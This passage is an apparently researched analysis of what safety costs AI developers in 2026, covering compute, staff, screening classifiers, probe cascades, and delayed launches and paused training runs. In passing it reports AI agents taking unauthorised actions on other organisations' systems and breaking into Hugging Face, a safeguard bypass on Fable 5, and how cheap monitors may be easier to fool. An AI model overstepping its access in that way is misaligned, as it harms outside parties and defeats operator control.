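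This threshold depends on the starting shares. If capability research takes more than 64% of all compute, taking compute from it delays it so little that it is the cheaper source whatever happens afterwards. Gan calculates that at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, and he concludes that the compute should come from capability research. As he acknowledges, that 73% includes free users. Subtracting Tom's Hardware's upper estimate for free users leaves 66%, barely above the threshold, and that still includes safety research and everyday internal use, so the accounts don't show whether capability research exceeds 64%.

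How quickly the value of extra service to customers levels off matters even more. If it levels off faster than the square root, the case for taking compute from research is stronger. With a fourth root, taking it from research loses less value even if customers get all the freed compute afterwards. If the value levels off more slowly, with a power of three quarters, the compute should come from customers even when they can't use what is freed later. The elasticity estimates suggest fast levelling off, which favours taking compute from research, but they describe short-run behaviour.

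Gan's model contains no prices and only one company, so it can't provide an estimate of any price edge for followers. It suggests that a developer can expand safety research without charging customers more or serving them less in the short run. But the developer would reach the next level of capability later, which would shorten its lead over followers.

### Safety training and the alignment tax

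Teaching a model to follow instructions and decline harmful requests used to take very little compute. The standard example is InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 adaptation of its GPT-3 model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the largest version needed 4.9 petaflop/s-days of training on example answers and 60 more of reinforcement learning. A petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a quadrillion calculations per second. Training GPT-3 itself had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days, so these steps added 1.8%.

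At the same ratio, this training would add $9 million to a $500 million run. Developers now use far more reinforcement learning, largely to make models better at reasoning and long tasks, so the old ratio is a poor guide to the total cost of this stage. The part done only for safety could still be small.

Safety training can make a model less capable, and that loss may matter more than the expense of the training. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some reading and translation tests, although mixing some of the original training text back in recovered most of the loss. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that safety training made reasoning models refuse harmful requests again but also made them worse at reasoning. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller loss after training reasoning models on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Safety scores rose by 40%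 on average, and reasoning scores fell by 1.1%.

A 1.1% drop in reasoning scores would have cost Anthropic $0.18 billion in the first half of 2026, about half what it spent on safety compute, if customers paid in proportion to those scores. The actual loss could be smaller or larger, because many customers wouldn't notice the difference, while some who want the best available model might switch. Both experiments also added safety training to models that had already learned to reason, so a developer that trains for safety and reasoning together from the start may lose less.

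### How much a product needs anyway

Some safety training pays for itself. Human raters preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The training had made the smaller model more useful than one over 100 times its size, and a smaller model is much cheaper to run.

Oversight of AI agents also has an ordinary business purpose. In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at a time doing research and engineering on its main internal platform, according to Soni. The company screened every action before an agent carried it out, and in a month it blocked at least 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Any company that lets so many agents work on its own systems would want protection against expensive mistakes. Most of the work Anthropic gave its 150 reassigned engineers has a similar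 justification, since business customers expect their data to stay private and the service to stay up.

Other safety research is harder to justify commercially. A follower can sell today's models without studying how to control much more capable ones, or it can wait for leaders to publish what they learn. Anthropic told investors that the returns on its safety spending are unclear, according to Business Today, although it also said it believes "the market will reward it".

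The table combines the staff and compute estimates. It doubles the first-half figures to estimate a full year and assumes that a commercial product would need half of the work anyway.

| Per year | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Safety compute | $0.71 billion | $0.79 billion |
| Safety staff | $0.13 billion (265 people at $500,000) | $0.80 billion (795 people at $1 million) |
| **Broad count** | **$0.84 billion (2.6% of revenue)** | **$1.58 billion (4.9% of revenue)** |
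| **Narrow count (half)** | **$0.42 billion (1.3% of revenue)** | **$0.79 billion (2.4% of revenue)** |

The assumption that a follower could drop half may be more accurate for staff than for compute. Anthropic's 6% already excludes work that advanced safety and capability equally, so a follower might be able to drop more than half of that compute. Dropping all of the safety compute and half of the staff would save 2.4% to 3.6% of revenue.

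## How much do classifiers add to each request?

By Anthropic's own figures, classifiers added about 1% to 5% to the cost of serving its models in January 2026. A year earlier, its published system had added almost 24%. Most of the fall came from reusing calculations that the main model makes anyway, and from running the expensive check only on the few requests that look suspicious. At Anthropic's margins in the first half of 2026, an overhead of 1% to 5% equals 0.15% to 0.7% of revenue.

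### Why screening costs anything

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026) describes how the company builds a screening classifier, which is usually a small language model. Staff write a set of rules, called a constitution, which might allow help with college chemistry homework but forbid help with making chemical weapons. Claude then writes many examples of allowed and forbidden content, and the classifier learns from them. In use, the classifier processes the same text as the main model and gives it a score. If the score passes a threshold, the system blocks the answer.

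Making the examples is cheap. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used about 70,000 of them in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025). If each took 2,000 tokens, writing them all at $15 per million tokens would cost $2,100. Running the classifier costs far more, because it has to process every request, and nearly all requests are harmless.

The amount of computation a classifier adds depends mainly on its size. A model needs roughly two calculations per parameter for each token, according to a rule of thumb in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A main model with 27 billion parameters therefore needs about 54 billion calculations per token, and a classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. If both process the same text, the classifier adds about 15%. A larger classifier usually catches more, but adds more computation to every request.

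Screening adds little delay for customers. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a small classifier can check a prompt while the main model is still processing it, so the answer doesn't have to start any later.

### The 2025 system

The first version Anthropic described publicly used two separate classifiers, one for the customer's prompt and one for the model's answer. Anthropic reported in February 2025 that they added 23.7% to the computation needed to run Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An earlier prototype, which outside testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking, required more computation and refused too many harmless requests.

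In Anthropic's random sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with the improved version. That is about 19 extra refusals, too few to rule out chance.

Cunningham and colleagues give a similar overhead, about 25%, for using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but no false-refusal rate for that pairing. Both overhead figures fit the rule of thumb if the classifiers are about a quarter the size of the model they guard.

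### Reusing the main model's calculations

As a model processes text, it produces activations, which are long lists of numbers that represent each token at each layer. A probe uses these activations directly, while a separate classifier starts again from the raw text. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a weight learned in training and adds up the results to get a score.

Anthropic calculated that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 calculations per token. A 4-billion-parameter classifier needs roughly 21,000 times as many. The probe would add less than 0.001% to the main model's computation.

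The difficulty is accuracy. Cunningham and colleagues compared several cheap designs with separate classifiers of four sizes, all trained to spot requests about biological weapons:

- A probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest separate classifier, which added 0.6% to the computation. A short dangerous passage can disappear in the average of a long text.
- A probe that kept a running average and reported its highest value did better. It performed between the classifiers that added 2% and 9%, at an overhead of about 0.1%.
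- A copy of the main model's final layer, retrained as a classifier, slightly outperformed the separate classifier that added 25%. Its own overhead was about 4.25%.

The 0.1% and 4.25% are illustrative, because the true values depend on details of the model that Anthropic keeps secret. The experiment covered only prompts, and nobody had yet attacked the new designs directly. The experiment also doesn't give a false-refusal rate comparable to the 0.38 points, because the researchers compared the designs at settings that wrongly flagged between 0.1% and 10% of harmless test prompts, some of which were borderline cases.

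### A cheap check followed by an expensive one

A developer can combine a cheap check with an accurate one. Every request goes through the cheap check, and only the suspicious ones go on to the expensive classifier. This design, a cascade, has a simple cost formula:

expected cost = cost of the cheap check + share escalated × cost of the expensive check

Suppose a million requests cost $10,000 to serve. Running an expensive classifier on all of them would add $1,500, or 15%. Running a probe on all of them would add $10, and if it escalated 5.5% of them to the expensive classifier, that would add another $82.50. The total overhead would be $92.50, or 0.9%. If the probe escalated 20% of requests, the overhead would be $310, or 3.1%.

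The cheap check runs on every request, so the overhead can't fall below the cost of that check. If it cost $500 instead of $10, the overhead would be at least 5% even if it escalated nothing. Replacing a small classifier with a probe can therefore save more than making the classifier escalate fewer requests.

Escalation also makes false alarms less of a problem. A request that the cheap check wrongly flags goes to a better classifier, which will usually let it through, so the developer can set the cheap check's threshold low without annoying many customers. But a dangerous request that gets past the cheap check never reaches the better classifier, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that attackers may find the cheap check easier to fool. To guard against this, a developer has to escalate more traffic, which costs more.

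In one experiment, a cascade cut the computation needed for screening by more than a factor of ten with little loss of accuracy. Its largest classifier was as big as the main model, so running that classifier on every prompt would have added about 100% to the computation. The cascade could still add up to 10%.

### The 2026 system and its baselines

Anthropic's 2026 paper describes four designs. The first is a version of the 2025 system, with separate classifiers for prompts and answers. The second replaces these with an "exchange" classifier, which judges each answer together with its prompt. This makes the system harder to defeat but raises its cost by half. The third puts a smaller classifier in front of the exchange classifier to form a cascade, and the fourth replaces the smaller classifier with a probe. In this last design, the score for an escalated request combines the results of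 the probe and the exchange classifier.

The paper gives costs relative to the earlier system, which it sets at 100. The third column below converts them to a share of serving cost, assuming the earlier system added 23.7%.

| Design | Relative cost | Approximate overhead | Requests refused on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 23.7% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 35.6% | 0.038% |
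| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 6.6% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.8% | 0.050% |

The last conversion is 23.7% × 0.035 = 0.83%, close to the roughly 1% overhead that Anthropic reports in its summary for Claude Opus 4 traffic. The match is approximate because Anthropic measured the 23.7% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the earlier system in the 2026 paper guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

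The paper's headline 40-fold reduction in compute compares the final system with the exchange classifier (150 ÷ 3.5 = 43). Compared with the earlier system, the reduction is about 29-fold, so dividing that system's 23.7% overhead by 40 would give too low a figure (0.6%). The paper also reports a 100-fold reduction, measured on a test set against running a small classifier on every exchange.

The cascade formula reproduces most of these results. In the cascade of two classifiers, the smaller one cost about a third as much as the larger one and escalated about 10% of traffic, so the total is 1/3 + 0.10 ≈ 0.43 times the cost of running the larger classifier on all traffic. The probe in the final system costs almost nothing and escalated about 5.5%, so the total falls to about 0.055. That is 7.9 times lower, close to the reported reduction of about eight times. An overhead of 0.83% at an escalation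 rate of 5.5% implies that the larger classifier would add about 15% if it ran on all traffic.

The cascade of two classifiers cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier, but according to the paper, updating the larger classifier alone accounted for a threefold saving. A developer that copied the cascade without the newer models would save less.

The improvement in false refusals depends even more on the baseline. Anthropic describes the final rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, as an 87% drop from the 0.38 points in 2025. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the drop is 32%. The last redesign greatly reduced the compute needed for screening, but both intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one.

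### Google DeepMind's results

Other developers have reached similar designs. According to Anthropic's paper, OpenAI uses a light topic filter that calls a more expensive classifier only when necessary. The most detailed outside evidence comes from Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which tested ways to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The results informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini, its main family of models.

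Monitoring every request with a model as capable as the one it guards could double the cost. In one study, probes cost over 10,000 times less than using a language model as the monitor and were nearly as accurate. The selected probe had a weighted error of 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-sized model. A cascade of the probe and Flash made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

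If Flash guarded a model of its own size, checking everything could add as much as 100% to the cost of each request, while the cascade would add about 2%. The 2% figure comes from a competitor of Anthropic working on a different kind of misuse, and it is close to Anthropic's 1%. But both companies measured their own systems, and both benefit from showing that their safeguards are affordable.

Kramár and colleagues also report that the cascade had a lower error rate than Flash alone when it sent 8% of requests to Flash. If all requests were equally long, that would cut the cost 12.5-fold, not 50-fold. Either the 50-fold saving comes from a setting that sent fewer requests to Flash, or the escalated requests were shorter than average. The share in the cascade formula should therefore be the share of text that the expensive classifier processes, not the share of requests.

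False alarms were much more common than in Anthropic's system. The selected probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short requests and 6.7% of harmless security questions that resemble attacks. Flash on its own wrongly flagged 0.3% of the ordinary requests and 14.1% of the security questions. These rates come from test sets, so they don't show how often Gemini refuses its customers. But they suggest that screening for cyberattacks is harder than screening for biological weapons, because people who defend computers ask many of the same questions as people who attack them. A developer that adds this kind of screening may have to escalate more requests or accept more false refusals.

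Probes also have a fixed cost that separate classifiers don't. A probe depends on the activations of one model, so the developer has to train a new one for each release. Training Google's probes on very long texts cost 22 times as much as training them on short ones. Google avoided most of that expense by designing probes that could be trained on short texts and still work on long ones.

### Why Amodei's figure is higher

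In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that classifiers that block help with biological weapons are "close to 5% of total inference costs" in some models, and that they cut into the company's margins. This share is about five times the research figure from the same period.

The most likely reason is that customers were still using older versions. Anthropic tested its final design on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, where a new system scores real traffic without acting on the results, so an earlier version was presumably still protecting customers. The cascade of two classifiers works out at 6.6%, so a mixture of older and newer designs could easily come to about 5%.

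The percentage also depends on the size of the main model. Anthropic's 1% is for Claude Opus 4, a large model that is expensive to run. A classifier costs the same to run on a given text whichever model it guards, so it adds a larger percentage when the main model is cheaper. If a smaller model costs a fifth as much to serve as Opus 4, the same screening adds 5%. With 5.5% of traffic escalated, the overhead reaches about 5.5% when the main model is as cheap to run as the classifier. Model size probably explains only part of the gap, because the models that Amodei lists as needing these protections are three versions of Opus and Claude Sonnet 4.5, none of which is especially small.

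The research figures measure computation, but a company pays for machines, including the time they sit idle. If the machines that run the classifier are busy 40% of the time and those that run the main model are busy 80% of the time, each calculation costs twice as much on the classifier's machines. A classifier that adds 1% to computation would then add 2% to the cost in dollars.

Amodei mentions the cost while warning that competitors could save money by removing their classifiers, so a high figure helps his argument, whereas engineers presenting a new design benefit from a low one. His phrase "some models" also suggests that 5% is the upper end for Anthropic's products and that the average is lower. A range of 1% to 5% is reasonable for early 2026, and the true figure has probably moved towards the lower end if Anthropic has since put the probe-based system into general use.

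### Classifiers as a share of revenue

The table converts these percentages into money by applying three overheads to Anthropic's cost of serving paying customers. That cost was 14.6% of revenue in the first half of 2026 and 88% a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's figures from the prospectus.

| Overhead on serving cost | Cost, first half of 2026 | Share of 2026 revenue | Share of 2025 revenue |
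|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (final system) | $24 million | 0.15% | 0.9% |
| 5% (Amodei's figure) | $119 million | 0.7% | 4.4% |
| 23.7% (2025 system) | $564 million | 3.5% | 21% |

The bottom right-hand figure is hypothetical, but it shows why the early system was hard to use widely. The system would have cost 21% of revenue at a company that kept only 12% after serving its customers. Cheaper classifiers and higher margins together reduced that cost to between 0.15% and 0.7% of revenue.

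Serving free users raises the cost of a 5% overhead to as much as $151 million, or 0.9% of revenue. When machines are scarce, lost sales could approach 5%. Over a full year, 5% of paid serving costs would be $238 million, which is more than the high estimate for testing models ($147 million) but less than a third of the low estimate for safety staff and the computation they use.

The percentages could also rise again as models become more efficient. In September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic announced that Opus 5.5 had cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, through a lower price and greater efficiency. If the cost of serving a model fell by 40% and the classifier's cost stayed the same, an overhead of 1% would become 1.7%, and a classifier that took 5% of the total bill would take 8%. The increase would be smaller if the new model used fewer tokens per task,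 because the classifier would also have less text to process. Classifiers are getting cheaper too, as the threefold saving from updated models shows.

### Buying a classifier and watching long sessions

A follower can pay another company to screen its traffic instead of building its own screening, but the cheapest design may not be available. A probe needs the main model's activations, which an outside service doesn't have if it receives only text. The service has to run a separate classifier on everything or screen first with a smaller one, and its price must also include a profit.

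Such a fee adds proportionally more to the price of cheap models. A service that charged 50 cents per million tokens would add 10% to the price of a model that sells for $5 per million tokens and double the price of one that sells for 50 cents. A follower that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can instead read the model's activations and train a probe on them. Its screening could then cost about as little as a leader's, provided it has staff who can build the system and someone to test it.

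Agents that work for hours are harder to screen cheaply, because harm may become visible only over many steps. Suppose a session has 100 exchanges of equal length, the probe escalates 5.5% of them, and the full classifier would add 15% if it ran on everything. The overhead depends on how much text the classifier has to process each time:

| What the full classifier processes after an escalation | Approximate overhead |
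|---|---|
| Only the escalated exchange | 0.8% |
| The session so far, with earlier calculations stored | Up to 15% |
| The session so far, from the beginning each time | 42% |

The last row follows from 5.5 escalations per session. The classifier processes about 50 exchanges on average for each one, for a total of 278, nearly three times the length of the session. Storing earlier calculations prevents this repetition, and Anthropic does this to limit the computation its exchange classifier needs while an answer is still being written. The probe needs little computation in all three cases because it can update a running score with each new token.

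Longer sessions are also more likely to include a false refusal. If 0.05% of exchanges were falsely refused, independently of one another, about 5% of 100-exchange sessions would include at least one. False refusals probably cluster in sessions about biology or chemistry, so fewer customers would see one, but those who did would see them repeatedly.

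## What does a delayed launch or a paused training run cost?

Delaying a major model by 30 days in the first half of 2026 would have cost Anthropic about $230 million in gross profit, assuming the model would have raised revenue by 10%. Classifiers would cost about as much in a full year, at the upper estimate of 5% of serving costs. The 10% is an assumption because nobody can observe the sales lost to a delay. Pausing a training run usually costs less than holding back a finished product, since the developer can use the machines for other work and may make up some of the time later.

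### Lost sales, idle computers and a shorter lead

A delay can cost a developer the sales a new model would have added, the use of the computers reserved for it, and part of its lead over rivals. In money, the cost is roughly:

cost of delay = D·r·m + K − P

D is the delay in days, r is the extra revenue the model would have brought in per day, and m is the gross margin. K is the cost of idle computers. P is the gross profit from customers who wait and buy after the launch.

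Only extra revenue counts in r, because customers keep paying for the older models. P is probably small for a company like Anthropic. The Indian Express reported that about 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from customers who pay by usage. A business that used an older model in May won't pay to redo that work in June, although it may postpone a project that only the new model can handle.

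K can be large because developers book computers years ahead. The Indian Express lists minimum commitments by Anthropic to Google, Amazon and Microsoft totaling $269.4 billion. Anthropic owes most of that however little computing it uses. Suppose a $500 million training run takes 100 days, so its machines cost $5 million a day. Leaving them idle for 30 days wastes $150 million. If the company finds equally useful work for nine tenths of them, the waste falls to $15 million.

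Pausing a training run can bring in money when customers are waiting. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* called compute a possible bottleneck at current growth rates, since Anthropic can't sell what it lacks the capacity to run. At the first-half rate of $6.84 in revenue per dollar spent serving paying customers, moving $15 million of machines from training to that work would bring in up to $100 million, if the machines suited it.

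The lead over rivals affects the cost through r and P, so it has no separate term. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $9 million a day until a follower matches it, 122 days after the model is ready. Launching immediately earns $1.1 billion in extra revenue, and launching 30 days late permanently loses $270 million of that. But if the follower trains on the leader's published outputs, the delay may hold the follower back by 30 days too. The leader then still gets its 122 days, and P offsets nearly all of the loss.

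Customers who leave during the delay and don't come back can cost more than the delay itself. If customers who provided 1% of Anthropic's first-half revenue had moved to a rival for a year, Anthropic would have lost about $330 million in sales. The loss could be several times larger, because the customers it had in September 2025 were spending about nine times as much a year later.

### Thirty days at Anthropic

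Anthropic's first-half revenue was $16.29 billion, or about $90 million a day. If a new model would add 10% to that, or $9 million a day, delaying it by 30 days would forgo $270 million of revenue, or $230 million of gross profit at an 85% margin. Running classifiers for a month at 5% of serving costs would cost about $20 million.

The table varies the two weakest assumptions and leaves out idle computers.

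| Revenue the model would add | Nothing recovered later | Half recovered | 90% recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $69 million | $34 million | $7 million |
| 10% | $230 million | $115 million | $23 million |
| 30% | $689 million | $344 million | $69 million |

A month's delay costs more than a month of classifiers in every case but one. Fast growth also raises the cost of a delay. Anthropic took in $184 million a day in the third quarter, so a three-day delay would have cost it about $550 million in revenue, or $470 million in gross profit if its margin had stayed at 85%.

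These figures assume that the next model still arrives on time. If every later launch also slips, Anthropic loses a month of growth, which costs much more. Its third-quarter revenue was just over twice the quarterly average for the first half, which works out to growth of about 18% a month. Delaying that growth by a month would leave revenue about 15% lower for as long as the growth lasted. On a year of revenue at the first-half pace, that is $4.9 billion. This is an extreme upper limit, because Anthropic also grew by adding computers and because customers found more uses for the models they already had.

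### How much of a lead a delay uses up

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones. Amodei estimates that the American companies are usually a few months apart at most and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the two estimates cover much the same followers but differ on the size of the gap.

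| Size of the lead | Used up by a 30-day delay | By six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Three months (one reading of "a few months") | 33% | 46% |
| Four months (Epoch AI, open-weight models) | 25% | 34% |
| Six to 12 months (Amodei, Chinese models) | 8–16% | 12–23% |

The percentages hold only if followers keep moving at full speed. They also don't distinguish between a delayed launch and a paused training run. A developer that holds back a finished model loses time on the market but keeps its research lead, because it can still use the model internally. A developer that pauses training falls behind in both research and the market.

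Each week of delay matters more when models are improving faster. METR, which spent August to October 2026 inside Anthropic, estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as a year earlier. By that estimate, six weeks of work in late 2026 produced roughly as much progress as 12 weeks in 2025. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times for the speed-up and estimated that about 80% of it came from Anthropic's own use of AI.

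### Mythos, held for four months

The longest 2026 delay with a known end affected a finished model. Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when stronger safeguards against cyberattacks were ready. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from a post by Amodei, who wrote that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In April, Anthropic gave access to a small group that included Amazon, Apple and Microsoft so they could look for weaknesses in their own products, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026).

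If the models would have added 10% to revenue, a 120-day delay cost $1.08 billion in sales and $0.92 billion in gross profit. The lost gross profit is more than the low estimate for a full year of safety staff and the compute they use ($0.84 billion).

Several things lower this figure. According to R&D World, Anthropic was already selling Mythos to its partners at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus, though it also promised up to $100 million in free credits, so some of those sales brought in no cash. The launch may also have been delayed for reasons other than safety. MediaPost described a leaked draft in which Anthropic called the model expensive to run and not yet ready for general release, and R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* argued that a shortage of compute probably influenced the decision.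 If half of the delay had causes other than safety, the safeguard cost falls to $0.46 billion.

The effect on Anthropic's lead is easier to see. Constantin reported that, in October, Anthropic said GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had the technology and four months after it went on general sale, so the delay took up roughly half the time before a Chinese model nearly caught up. However, hacking is only one skill, and Anthropic blocks most hacking requests in the version it sells to the public.

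### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

Developers held back training or launches at least six times in the second half of 2026.

| What the company held back | When | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models it meant to release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, and signs of dangerous hacking ability in its Astra model |
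| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | New security requirements after the same events |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments and some cybersecurity tests | Several weeks, made public by 1 September | Its agents' unauthorised access to other organisations' systems |
| OpenAI: training of its latest models | From late September | Further incidents with its agents |
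| OpenAI: the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved by 28 September | Its researchers' safety concerns |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next base model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Protection against theft, and alignment |

OpenAI explained the August pauses in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence suggested that Astra might reach the top level of hacking ability on OpenAI's risk scale.

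Much of OpenAI's work continued during the pause. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company as saying it was conducting "smaller-scale training and evaluations" while the largest run was paused. If that run used $5 million of compute a day, leaving its machines idle for two weeks would cost $70 million. Reassigning nine tenths of them to other work would cut that to $7 million. OpenAI hasn't said how many it reassigned.

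It is also unclear whether customers got Astra any later. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that OpenAI hadn't set a clear release date before it slowed the work. OpenAI later explained that the run that restarted on 28 August was for future versions, so any delay there affects later products. At OpenAI's average 2025 revenue of $36 million a day, a two-week delay in launching a model that adds 10% to revenue would forgo about $50 million in sales. OpenAI's revenue had presumably grown by August 2026, which would raise that figure.

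When OpenAI launched Astra, it used a cheaper method than delay. It planned a broad release but at first limited the strongest hacking functions to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*. In the Anthropic example, if the restricted functions accounted for a tenth of the model's extra revenue, a staged release would cost $0.9 million a day in revenue, compared with $9 million for holding back the whole model.

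The Associated Press reported the September pause, and KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates the end of the GPT-6.1 Astra rollout to 28 September. A developer that shelves a model loses that model's sales until a successor replaces it. If a company the size of Anthropic in the first half of the year shelved an update worth 5% of revenue and launched a better one 90 days later, it would lose $405 million in sales and $344 million in gross profit. It would also waste some of the training, though a successor can reuse the data, the methods and often the base model.

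Anthropic's summer pause was narrower. After the three incidents it disclosed in July, the company stopped outsiders' cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). In the same period, it stopped using the training environments it considered riskiest. A model can practise on other tasks in the meantime, so the main loss is probably slower improvement in the skills those environments taught.

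### Anthropic's delay from November to January

Anthropic first disclosed the delay to its next base model in its prospectus. It had put off pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, by more than a month to protect the model's parameters from theft. The company warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. On 30 November Amodei said the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, and that Anthropic would extend it if the safety work wasn't good enough by then.

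Amodei said no incident prompted the decision. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic used the time to set up highly restricted computing clusters, improve its training data, and move more than 100 extra employees to safety and security projects. At $500,000 to $1 million a year each, 100 people cost $6 million to $12 million over six weeks.

The later launch could cost far more than their pay. If the finished model arrives 42 days late and would have added 10% to third-quarter revenue, Anthropic loses about $770 million in sales, or $660 million in gross profit at the old margin. If better data and preparation let it make up half the time, the lost gross profit falls to $330 million. Customers won't notice any loss until the model would have gone on sale, probably well into 2027.

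Some of this work would have been necessary anyway, such as fixing the more than 18,000 security issues that Anthropic found in its internal systems, according to Mathur. But a follower that plans to publish its model's parameters has no reason to guard them against theft. The security part of the delay is therefore entirely an extra cost relative to that follower, but only partly an extra cost relative to one that keeps its parameters secret.

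Outsiders can't check the length of the delay because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. Tech Trenches still believes there was a delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic also kept releasing products, with Opus 5.5 on 22 September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. It has since held back the general release of some newer models until it can detect misuse better, and that hold could affect sales sooner than the training delay.

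Anthropic's rival Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Investors nevertheless seemed untroubled by Anthropic's delay. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei described the delay, WPXI reported. The rise is weak evidence that the delay cost Anthropic little, because the company had already disclosed most of it in its prospectus, and index funds had to buy the shares that day for an unrelated reason, as Tech Trenches notes.

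Amodei says Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't, or circumstances leave it no choice. In February 2026 Anthropic had withdrawn an earlier promise to pause training if a model's capabilities outran its ability to control them. The company evidently expected to lose more from a binding promise to stop than from a delay whose length it could choose.

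### Waiting before a new model helps build the next

Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Safety and security work is exempt once the company has cleared the model for internal use. Amodei wants a law that makes every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days.

The amount of research lost to a delay depends on how much better the new model is at research than the old one, which researchers can keep using. If the new model would speed up research by 10%, a 14-day wait loses 1.4 days of work at the old speed, which the company can make up in about 1.3 days at the new speed. A 90-day wait takes about eight days to make up. If the new model would double the speed of research, the two waits take seven and 45 days to make up.

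Assuming four major releases a year and a 10% gain from each, Anthropic's 14-day rule sets progress back by about five days a year, and a 90-day rule by about 33. If the 90-day rule were law, it would slow all American leaders together and barely change their relative positions. Chinese followers not covered by the law would gain up to 33 days a year on them.

### Why the Fable 5 suspension doesn't count

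Claude Fable 5 was off the market for about 18 days in June 2026 because of a US government order. Anthropic released the model on 9 June, and on 12 June the government barred all foreign nationals from using it and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after the government lifted the order.

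The government acted after it learned that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration was concerned that hostile users might get around the model's protections. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that other public models could find the same flaws without a safeguard bypass. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

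On the 10% assumption, the suspension cost Anthropic about $140 million in gross profit. Skipping safeguards wouldn't save a follower this money and would leave it more exposed to such an order, because the government's complaint was that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak.

### Two earlier delays

In 2022 Anthropic had a working version of Claude and chose not to release it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November that year. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reports that Anthropic opened the first Claude only to users it approved, and that the general public had to wait until Claude 2 came out on 11 July 2023, more than seven months after ChatGPT.

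The formula gives almost no cost for this decision, since Anthropic had hardly any revenue to increase. But Anthropic probably lost the chance to make the first chatbot that most people tried. In 2025 OpenAI's revenue was still almost three times Anthropic's, though nobody can say how much of that gap resulted from the 2022 decision. Anthropic kept growing despite the gap, and its sales in the third quarter of 2026 exceeded OpenAI's for all of 2025.

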